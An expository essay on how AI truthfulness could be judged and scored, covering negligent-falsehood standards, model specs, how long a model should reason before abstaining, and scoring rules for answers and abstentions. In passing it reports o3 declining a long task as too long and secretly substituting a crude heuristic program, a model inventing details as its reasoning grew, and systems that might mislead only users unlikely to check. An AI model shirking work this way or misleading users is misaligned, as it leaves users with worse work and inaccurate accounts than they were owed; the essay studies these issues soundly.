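Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the smaller prime ends in 3, and a model answers "7". Evaluators who know the primes score the answer 0. The benchmark systems can't factor the number, so they score it 0.25, and the answer is negligent. If the prime had ended in 7, the evaluators would have scored the same guess 1, and it would have passed. But if nobody had kept the primes, the evaluators would also have to score it 0.25, and a bare "7" would be negligent even if it were true.

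As an exception, a stated probability isn't negligent if it lies between the evaluators' figure and the benchmark's, because the model has then done better than the benchmark. This exception allows some bad forecasts. A model that always replies "7, and I'm 97% sure" would pass whenever the prime does end in 7, because 97% lies between the evaluators' 100% and the benchmark's 25%. Over a thousand products, it would pass about 250 times and fail about 750, although its reasoning was equally poor every time.

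That is a good reason to evaluate whole systems as well as single statements, and Evans and colleagues list calibration among the properties to test. They also show why calibration isn't enough. A system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false, is perfectly calibrated but badly misleads anyone who asks about the false one.

They think penalties should rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood, and suggest (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup> as a possible measure, where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst cases. With *a* = 3 and the benchmark's scores, the answer "7" counts as 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.42, while "4" counts as 1 because no large prime ends in 4.

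### Should a weak model answer for what stronger models know?

Under this standard, a model can be negligent in giving a wrong answer even if it could not have worked out the right one. In Mohsenvand's multiplication test, Gemma 4 31B's 15 wrong products look negligent because four stronger models got perfect scores, whether or not Gemma could have detected its mistakes.

Evans and colleagues accept this because, if a system's own ability set the standard, unscrupulous companies could escape it by releasing systems that are weak or seem weak. A person who relies on a wrong multiplication result also loses just as much when a weak model supplied it. A weak model that can't match stronger ones at arithmetic can still decline to answer or say that it is unsure, which makes any error much less severe. Any sanction would fall on the developer or deployer, so even if "ought implies can" excuses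 the model, it does little to excuse a company that could have given the model a calculator.

However, recognising one's own limits is also an ability, which a weak model may lack and its developer may be unable to add cheaply. For example, a small model that runs on a phone with no internet connection can make mistakes that a model in a data centre would avoid. If its developer has to answer for all of them, the developer may make the model refuse nearly everything, or withdraw it. People who can't afford anything better would then lose a tool that was often right.

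The proposal softens this in places by comparing a model with systems built for similar purposes and by having evaluators limit those systems' resources to keep the test fair. But it doesn't settle how much of a model's budget belongs to its "situation". If the comparison systems have a calculator and the tested model does not, almost every wrong multiplication answer counts as negligent. It seems fairest to compare models on the same budget when judging how good a model is, but a budget the developer could easily have provided is the better comparison when judging whether the developer was careless.

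Comparing a system with other contemporary AI can also set too low a standard. If every system confidently invented last digits, none would look bad beside the others. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then build their own system for comparison, though this would be expensive in many fields. It would be cheap for the prime question, since a few facts about primes are enough to reach 25%.

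### How the standard tightens

As AI improves, evaluators would update the comparison systems and could also raise the threshold. Evans and colleagues expect a society to start with lenient rules, while AI falsehoods are easy to spot and do little harm. They expect it to make the rules stricter as systems get better at both telling the truth and misleading people.

A reply can therefore become negligent even though the model hasn't changed. A wrong 20-digit product would be excusable if no system could tell it from the right one, but not once ordinary systems can. Similarly, if AI systems gained a fast way to factor numbers like the evaluator's 2,048-bit one, the benchmark would become near-certainty in the right digit, and a model that still gave four digits 25% each would fall short of it.

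Where a falsehood could do great harm, Evans and colleagues would require a minimum level of truthfulness, even if no current AI system can reach it. Until one can, nobody should deploy a system in those settings. This is compatible with the principle that "ought implies can", since a company can always refrain from deploying a system.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI (2025) set out how the models behind its products should behave. OpenAI revises it often, most recently on August 18 and October 29, 2026.

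The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made "Do not lie" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" user-level rules, but "Express uncertainty" only a guideline, according to the list in blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user can override a user-level rule only explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model following the 2025 list could therefore omit its caveats because the user seemed to want only a digit, but it could not lie for that reason.

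According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes are relevant to questions too hard for a model to compute. The request "Factor this number and tell me the last digit of the smaller prime" assumes that the model can factor the number, and a model that accepts this premise is likely to invent a digit.

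In October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should be open about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the document.

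"What they know and do not know" is easier to apply to a stranger's birthday than to factoring 3233, where a model may not yet know the last digit of the smaller factor but could quickly work it out. With the 2,048-bit number, the model knows a correct procedure and knows that the digit is one of four, but it cannot find the answer. A principle about knowledge doesn't settle whether a model may say "I don't know" before it has tried, or how sure it must be to answer without a caveat. A confidence target, which states the level of confidence above which answering is worthwhile, would settle the second question.

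The values can also conflict, as thezvi points out. When a user insists on a single digit, faithfulness to intent conflicts with honesty, unless the model says "7, but this is a guess". thezvi's main complaint about the October version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

One example in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) does apply here. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. The 25% for each digit also depends on the assumption that the evaluator chose the primes at random, and a model could reasonably be expected to mention that assumption.

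Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. thezvi writes that the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, and he thinks the October revision widened the contrast. An evaluator can check whether each reply follows a rule about stating limits. An appeal to character, much like Williamson's tertiary norm, raises the question of what an honest and careful speaker would do. Such a speaker would not assert "7", but honesty and care alone don't determine whether to stop at "I don't know" or also name the four possible digits.

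### Five replies to the same question

The table applies these standards to five replies about the 2,048-bit product, again supposing that the smaller prime ends in 3.

| Reply | Is it true? | Is it a negligent falsehood? | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | No | Yes | Relies on a wrong digit |
| "7, but this is a guess" | The digit is wrong, the caveat is right | Probably not | Knows not to rely on it, but not how weak it is |
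| "I don't know" | Yes | No | Knows to ask elsewhere |
| "1, 3, 7 or 9, about 25% each" | Yes | No | Can price a bet on any digit |
| "This cannot be computed" | No, as worded | Yes, if taken literally | May give up on a question that has an answer |

Calling "7" a guess warns the user not to defer to it, and Evans and colleagues hold that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. But people also say "guess" when they are fairly sure. The user can't tell from the word whether the model was choosing from two digits or ten, and may assume that 7 is at least more likely than 1, 3 or 9.

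"I don't know" is a model's statement about itself. Evaluators have only indirect evidence about such statements until someone can read a model's knowledge from its internal workings. For instance, they could require the model to name a digit for each of many similar products and check whether it does better than chance.

The reply that lists four digits gives the user the most information and matches the benchmark, but it could still mislead. Evans and colleagues point out that a confidently stated probability suggests there is little reason to consult anyone else, and here the evaluator knows the answer. The AI could avoid suggesting this by saying, "I couldn't factor the number, but if the primes are random, it's 1, 3, 7 or 9, about 25% each."

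"This cannot be computed" is false because trial division would find the answer in a finite number of steps. It confuses a question beyond the model's resources with one that no procedure could answer. Even "nobody can compute this in practice" is unproven, since the hardness of factoring is a conjecture. "I can't compute this with the time and tools I have" would be true.

One possible defense of the reply is that most people would hear "cannot be computed" as "cannot be computed in practice". Evans and colleagues would weight each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it. Suppose 60% take it to be about practice, which scores 0.9, and 40% take it literally, which scores 0. The reply then scores 0.54, just above a threshold of 0.5. It would fail among mathematicians, who would mostly take it literally.

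### Can safe answers defeat the purpose?

A model can obey a rule against falsehoods by saying almost nothing, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness as well. They say a system should state only what is true and should also be willing to state truths when asked. They warn against measuring falsehoods per claim. A model could give the wrong answer "7" and add 99 true remarks, such as "the smaller prime is greater than 2", to bring its error rate down to 1%.

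A related worry is that models will fill every answer with caveats. Evans and colleagues reply that developers have a reason to limit caveats because users find them irritating. They seem to have been right about this pressure, since in March 2026 OpenAI advertised an update to GPT-5.3 Instant partly by saying that it reduced unnecessary caveats. But the same pressure could lead developers to remove useful caveats too, such as one telling the user that a digit is a guess.

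Caution can also mislead, so expressing less confidence doesn't always make a statement safer. If a model that routinely factors 60-digit numbers says "I don't know" about one of them, the user may conclude that the number is special. If a model's "very low confidence" answers turn out right 80% of the time, regular users will learn to take the phrase to mean 80%. Evans and colleagues suggest, in discussing privacy, that a system should refuse consistently so that a refusal reveals nothing. A similar rule would work here, but an evaluator could enforce it only by looking at many replies together.

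A deeper objection is that a system barred from making false statements may mislead users with true ones instead. For example, "Of the last ten numbers I factored, seven had a smaller prime ending in 7" might be true and still lead someone to bet on 7 for no good reason. If users trust certified systems more, they may be less on guard against such statements, and the standard could leave them worse off. Evans and colleagues answer that users can ask the system follow-up questions, a technique they call truthfulness amplification. If asked "Did you factor this number?", the model must either admit that it did not or tell a lie that is much easier to expose.

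Asking follow-up questions works well when there is one obvious thing to ask, but less well when users don't suspect anything. A system that can predict which users won't ask could mislead only them. Evaluators could automate the questions and put them to a system before its release, as Evans and colleagues propose, but such a test won't reproduce every real conversation.

Such a standard might also fail to measure truthfulness. Evaluators can penalise only what they judge to be false, so a developer who trains a system to pass is training it to satisfy the evaluators. This makes no difference for the evaluator's primes, which have an exact answer key, but it matters for the leading digit of the third number in the Benford test, where nobody has a key. For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing suitably cautious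 ones. "It begins with a 1" would then be negligent, even though nobody could show it to be false, and "It probably doesn't begin with a 1, but I can't check" would pass.

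## How hard must a model try before it says it does not know?

If a model replies "I don't know" when asked for the last digit of the smaller prime factor of 3233, it has given up too easily, because sixteen trial divisions would give the answer. The same reply is reasonable for a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. What a model can do depends on how much computation it can use, so "I don't know" may mean either that the question is out of reach or that the model stopped too soon, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone.

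### What more thinking is worth

I. J. Good's idea of weighing the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes suggests thinking further only if the expected gain outweighs the extra effort. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. A program treats each computation as an action and performs it only if the expected improvement in its final decision is worth the effort.

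*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example with primes. Someone sees a number and either says whether it is prime, winning $1,000 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or passes and collects $1. Without a computer, many people would pass on all but the simplest numbers. In the paper's model, the person chooses an algorithm and counts its running time against its winnings. The best algorithm may not test the number at all. About 96% of the numbers below 2<sup>40</sup> are not prime, so if the number is chosen at random from these, always answering "not prime" earns about $925 on average. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, that answer earns nothing on average, and testing the number becomes worthwhile.

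Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. If it is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. At 60% confidence, it would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain if it has to decide now.

But suppose further work costing 0.1 points would leave it either 95% or 25% sure, with equal chance. (The two figures have to average 60%, because a model that expected the work to raise its confidence on balance should be more confident already.) At 95% it would answer and expect 0.80 points. At 25% it would abstain and get nothing. The expected gain is

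0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.30,

so it should do the work. It should do so at any cost below 0.40. Work that could only leave it 70% or 50% sure would be worthless even if it were free, because the model would abstain either way.

By the same reasoning, a billion trial divisions on the 2,048-bit product are a waste, since they would almost certainly not change any credence. Halpern and Pass imagine someone who earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth 1. An informant offers to reveal the number to anyone who can factor the product of two large primes. The offer is worth 99 in the standard theory, which leaves out the effort of computing, but roughly nothing to someone who has to do the factoring.

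The right amount of effort also depends on how much the user minds waiting. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) sets a utility penalty per token and uses a controller to stop the model's reasoning when stopping maximises expected utility. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, contrast this kind of penalty with a cap, under which computation carries no penalty until the limit is reached. A user who wants an instant reply in effect sets a high penalty, so the model can fairly stop sooner for that user than for one who is happy to wait an hour.

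### Deciding how long to think

In the worked example, the model already had the probabilities of what the extra work might show. Working out such probabilities also takes computation, as Halpern and Pass point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). Deciding whether to work them out takes computation as well, which leads to the regress that troubled Savage.

One answer is that the rule is for evaluating decisions and does not require anyone to calculate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who can turn left, turn right, or first compute which is better. If computing takes effort, turning the better way at once is better than computing first. A model that stops at the right moment out of habit therefore satisfies the rule. This helps an outside evaluator judge the model, but it doesn't help the model decide when to stop.

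A more practical answer is to do the most demanding computation in advance. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* proposed analysing past attempts at problems offline to guide decisions made under time pressure. Choosing computations optimally is intractable, so *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) trains a program to approximate the optimal choice. Researchers now do something similar with language models. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, train models to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether it is worth attempting. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use test problems to set two thresholds, one that stops a model once it is confident and one that stops it early on problems it seems unable to solve.

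The regress also does little harm when a model can quickly judge how hard a question is. Counting digits takes almost no computation, and it is enough for a model to decide that it should try to factor 3233 but not a 617-digit product of random primes.

### More thinking, more answers

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 hard competition problems. They fixed the length of the reasoning at values from 500 to 8,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop early and cutting it off at the limit. They accepted an answer only if the model's confidence, calculated from its probabilities for the answer's tokens, passed a threshold.

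With no confidence threshold, longer reasoning produced more right answers, and R1's average confidence in its right answers rose too. With a high threshold, longer reasoning led the models to answer more questions but sometimes to get a smaller share of them right. Whether this improves the score depends on the penalty for errors. For example, a model that goes from 5 answers, all right, to 15 answers with 13 right becomes less accurate, but its score rises from 5 to 7 if each right answer earns one point and each error loses 3. If each error loses 20, the score falls to −27. When Jurayj and colleagues deducted one point per error, a 95% threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1 pulled well ahead of s1 at larger token budgets, although the two had looked similar when errors carried no penalty. But the test had only 30 problems, and the scores did not account for the cost of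 the tokens, so they can't show when a model should have stopped.

Other work suggests that longer reasoning eventually stops helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that accuracy started to fall beyond 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on easy problems was highest at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept improving up to about 8,000. Models can also stop too early. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which forcing s1 to continue past its conclusion raised its score on the same 30-problem exam from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems.

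### Does confidence outrun accuracy?

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess climate scientists' confidence in 300 published statements, on a scale from "low" to "very high". As the thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average overestimate grew from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% on a modest budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. These figures describe the model's estimates of other people's confidence, which it has no procedure for computing, so they are weak evidence about how sure a model becomes of its own arithmetic.

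The evidence on models' confidence in their own answers is more favourable to reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) predicts that confidence can rise faster than accuracy, but its results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, mostly show the opposite. Accuracy rose from 46.1% without reasoning to 73.9% with heavy reasoning, and the excess of confidence over accuracy fell from 49.3 points to 24.5. These figures imply that average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so overconfidence halved because the model was right more often.

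*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as models reasoned, though forcing them to reason past their natural stopping point didn't necessarily help. The models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, so they would usually be overconfident on questions they had only a 25% chance of answering correctly. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence tracks correctness better in reasoning models than in others, but models in general adjust their confidence too little for the difficulty of the question.

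### When thinking replaces abstaining

Longer reasoning can also turn an abstention into a wrong answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions without search, and told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, but it made several answer more often. On one set of questions, 95.0% of the new errors that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at higher effort were on questions it had previously declined. In one case it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, inventing details along the way. Two other models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they abstained more.

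Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain that there was no improvement because thinking cannot add information about an arbitrary fact the model never stored. That limit doesn't apply to determinable questions such as the one about 3233, but the factors of the 2,048-bit product are effectively arbitrary facts, since no feasible thinking budget is enough to find them. A model that spends 30,000 tokens on the product will find no factor, and may well become confident in a digit without good reason.

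In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that lack necessary information, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight. When they raised the reasoning limit of s1.1, a later version of s1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems. On unanswerable ones, it abstained no more often in one set of maths problems and less often in another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, unlike their ordinary counterparts, tend to write at length on questions where they should abstain.

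These questions are not determinable, so the evidence in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) is more relevant. Chen and Li gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, maths problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Without intervention, the model usually reached the limit before answering. Making it stop thinking in time to answer produced many more right answers, but also many more wrong ones. The last column of the table scores the results as in the worked example, with 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one.

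| Method | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think until the tokens run out | 7.6% | 0.4% | 6.4 |
| Stop in time and always answer | 28.6% | 10.6% | −3.2 |
| Train for the limit, then withhold doubtful answers | 33.9% | 7.1% | 12.6 |

For the third method, Chen and Li first trained the model with a reward for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. They then withheld answers containing tokens to which the model had given unusually low probabilities. They argue that penalising errors during training can teach a weak model to give up. If it gets fewer than half its attempts at a problem right, and the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, it scores better by letting its time run out without answering, and then it makes too few attempts to improve. So it seems better to let a model try first and decide afterwards whether its answer is good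 enough to state.

### Effort in the wrong place

A model may also abstain because it used up its token budget on other questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems, with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order printed rather than looking for points they could earn with few tokens. On the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, while the correlation with its point value was only 0.11. DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously attempted an average of 4.7 questions out of 20. A model may therefore leave question 18 blank because it comes late in the exam, not because it is hard. Asking the models to plan spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth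 more points.

Low confidence doesn't seem to make models try much harder. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate when they reported more confidence, but low confidence didn't consistently lead to more reasoning in any of them.

### Must a model use its tools?

The rule of weighing effort against gain nearly always favours using a tool that is reliable and takes little effort. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes Good's principle that a rational person never turns down free information, because at worst it leaves them where they were. In apparent exceptions, the information is not really free. A model that is 60% sure of the product of two 20-digit numbers earns 0 by abstaining, but it could get the right product from a calculator and earn almost the full point. If it has a calculator, it should use it before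 saying "I don't know".

Even when extra tokens cost nothing, a model can mislead itself by thinking longer, because its reasoning may favor its first guess. A calculator's result doesn't depend on that guess.

A model should get permission before using a tool in a way that sends a user's confidential figures to an outside website or rents computers at the user's expense. A model can also use tools to avoid work. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 climate statements in one file, it replied that the task was too long, then wrote a program that guessed the ratings from phrases such as "very likely". It scored 40.7%, below the 44.0% that the older GPT-4o scored without a program. A shortcut like that may be acceptable if the user knows about it.

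In the same study, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. The published reports print the scientists' rating next to each statement, so the model may have found the answers there. That would make the test a poor measure of judgement, but it would still help a user who wanted the ratings.

With the 2,048-bit product, a model that can run code might spend a few seconds trying Fermat's method and others that work when the primes were badly chosen. These methods will almost certainly fail if the evaluator chose the primes at random, but the model may have no evidence of that except the evaluator's claim. If the quick attempt fails, the model should stop and assign a 25% probability to each possible digit.

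### Telling the user what would settle the question

Sometimes a model reaches its limit on a question that a larger budget would settle. The user pays for the tokens and waits for the answer, so the user should decide whether to go on, and can do so only if the model mentions the option. Halpern and Pass define the value of a faster computer as how much it would improve the best result a person can expect. By that measure, a scratchpad or calculator is worth a great deal to someone who wants a 20-digit product, while even a computer a thousand times faster is worth nothing to someone who wants to factor the 2,048-bit number. A sentence such as "I haven't worked this out, but I could with a calculator" or "No realistic budget would let me factor this" is therefore more useful than "I don't know".

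A missing fact can help more than extra computation. Halpern and Pass describe a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits and a valuable secret inside. Someone who learns the first 20 digits still knows nothing about the secret, but has only about a million combinations left to try instead of about 1.1 trillion. Similarly, Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone can quickly factor the product of two primes if they know the first half of one prime's digits, so a model could usefully tell the user to ask the evaluator for those digits.

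A model that says more effort would settle a question is predicting its own success, and it can be wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to make such a prediction before thinking and to give a separate confidence in their answer afterwards. The prediction is easiest for mechanical procedures such as long multiplication, where the model can count the steps in advance. It is much harder for a competition problem that needs an idea, where a model should probably say only that more time might help.

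A model working under a hard token limit should also stop while it has enough tokens left to say that it does not know. On most of Mohsenvand's longest multiplications, GLM-5.3 ran out of tokens before it could answer or explain that it needed more.

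## How should answers and abstentions be scored?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a model that guesses 1, 3, 7 or 9 for each of the evaluator's 2,048-bit products earns an average of 0.25 points per product, while a model that always replies "I don't know" earns 0. The guessing model scores higher even though "I don't know" is better for users who might rely on the digit.

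Kalai and colleagues call this binary grading. In Observation 1 of their 2025 paper, they prove that abstaining is never the best choice for a test-taker who knows that every reply earns either 1 or 0 and that abstaining always earns 0, but doesn't know which replies earn 1. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some reply other than an abstention must earn the point, and there are only finitely many replies, so the test-taker has to give at least one of them some chance of being right. That reply has an expected score above 0. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, which is better than abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

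Observation 1 describes the strategy that earns the most marks, which a model need not follow. But developers compete on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so the marking rule can shape what they build. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could still score below a made-up answer.

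### Confidence targets

The obvious repair is to deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target *t* and telling the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

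points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so a model that wants points should answer when its confidence exceeds the target and abstain otherwise.

At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and a guess at the last digit of the smaller prime scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the earlier example of a model deciding whether to keep working, and the same guess scores −2 on average. (The September 2025 text gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9. Below *t* = 0.25 guessing is the right policy, which makes sense where errors do little harm.

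The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table show the models' results under different targets, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
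| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

With no penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it made almost three times as many errors. With either penalty it scores much lower, and both models score worse than one that abstained on every question. The models weren't told about these penalties, so the last two columns don't show how they would have behaved under them.

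Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question. When the penalty is secret, a developer has to guess how cautious to make a model, and no model except a perfect one can be best for every penalty. Stating the penalty allows a single policy to be best for all of them. Kalai and colleagues call following this policy behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for probabilities.

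They also want the targets added to benchmarks that people already follow. A separate test of made-up answers would have little influence if every prominent leaderboard still rewarded guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a later version of the argument. It uses a different scale, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. This leads to the same decisions, because answering is worth *p* on average and abstaining is worth *t*.

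### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Under a confidence target, "I don't know" and "1, 3, 7 or 9, about 25% each" both score 0 points, although the second reply is more useful. To reward the second reply, an evaluator has to score its probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real credences.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the sum of squared errors used earlier to compare sets of credences, so lower is better. Suppose a model's real credence in a statement is *q* and it reports *p*. Its expected penalty on that statement is

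*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The same holds for a sum over ten digits, so the Brier score is proper.

The logarithmic score is a penalty of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a yes-or-no statement, the slope of the expected penalty has the same sign as *p* − *q*, so it falls until *p* reaches *q* and then rises. This rule is therefore proper too.

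Some natural-looking scoring rules give a model a reason to misreport its credence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability *p* and the truth (1 or 0), a model with a credence of 25% in "the digit is 7" has an expected penalty of 0.25(1 − *p*) + 0.75*p* = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, which is lowest when it reports 0%. With the same credence in each of the four possible digits, it would do best by reporting 0% for all of them, even though one must be correct.

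The next table gives the average scores of four forecasts for the evaluator's 2,048-bit products.

| Forecast for the last digit | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 10% on each of the ten digits | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| 97% on one of the four, 1% on each of the other three | 1.44 | 5.0 |
| 100% on one of the four | 1.50 | Infinite |

Both rules rank the forecasts in the same order, but they penalize extreme confidence differently. Going from 97% to certainty worsens the Brier score by only 0.06 points on average. Under the logarithmic score, a single certain forecast that turns out wrong makes a model's average infinitely bad, regardless of its other forecasts. Evaluators who use the logarithmic score often impose a minimum probability, which makes the score slightly improper near the extremes.

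Either score needs a rule for questions on which a model gives no forecast. If the evaluator leaves these questions out, the model can improve its average by forecasting only for numbers it can factor. One fix is to treat "I don't know" as a forecast of 10% on every digit, which has a Brier score of 0.90. A model that instead puts 25% on each of the four possible digits improves its score by 0.15, to 0.75. This difference fairly measures how much more it has told the user.

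Confidence targets and the Brier score are closely related. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence *p*, and the evaluator draws *t* at random between 0 and 1, submitting the answer only if *p* is above *t*. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the scale where abstaining earns *t*, the average result is

*py* + (1 − *p*<sup>2</sup>)/2 = (1 + *y*)/2 − (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>/2.

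The last term is half the squared error of the stated confidence, and the other term depends only on whether the answer is right. A Brier score therefore averages over users with every possible tolerance for error, while a confidence target applies only to users with one particular tolerance.

### Does the model know which answers to trust?

The earlier model can factor the short half of its products and guesses among four digits for the long half. It is perfectly calibrated if it states 62.5% confidence every time, and also if it states 100% on the short products and 25% on the long ones. But a user can tell from the stated confidence which answers to trust only in the second case.

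AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this difference. It is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. On 1,000 products, the second version gets 375 wrong, all of them long ones. Of its 625 right answers, 500 have a higher confidence than any wrong one and 125 have the same confidence as the wrong ones, so its AUROC is (500 + 62.5)/625 = 0.90. The version that always states 62.5% gets 0.50, which is chance level.

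AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that gave 60% confidence to the short products and 59% to the long ones would also get 0.90, though its numbers would badly mislead anyone who bet on them. A low AUROC isn't always a fault. On a test made up only of 2,048-bit products, a model that sensibly gives every guess 25% confidence gets 0.50, because it has no basis for ranking one guess above another.

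A risk-coverage curve shows what a user would gain by accepting only the more confident answers. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With confidences of 100% and 25%, the model's risk is 0% at 50% coverage, 25% at 75% coverage and 37.5% at 100% coverage. The version that always gives 62.5% confidence has a risk of about 37.5% at any coverage. The curve helps compare a bold model with a cautious one because it shows their error rates at the same coverage.

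Calibration error does not measure whether answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right and states 0% has an error of 100%, even though only its stated confidence is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, every published accuracy on it was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A developer could reduce calibration error without changing any answers by making the model state lower confidence. This would help only users who read the confidence, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding low-confidence answers is often better.

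### Do models respond to stated penalties?

A confidence target can lead a model to abstain only if the model takes the target into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 1,000 trivia questions on 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon stated the rule in the *Nature* paper's wording. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

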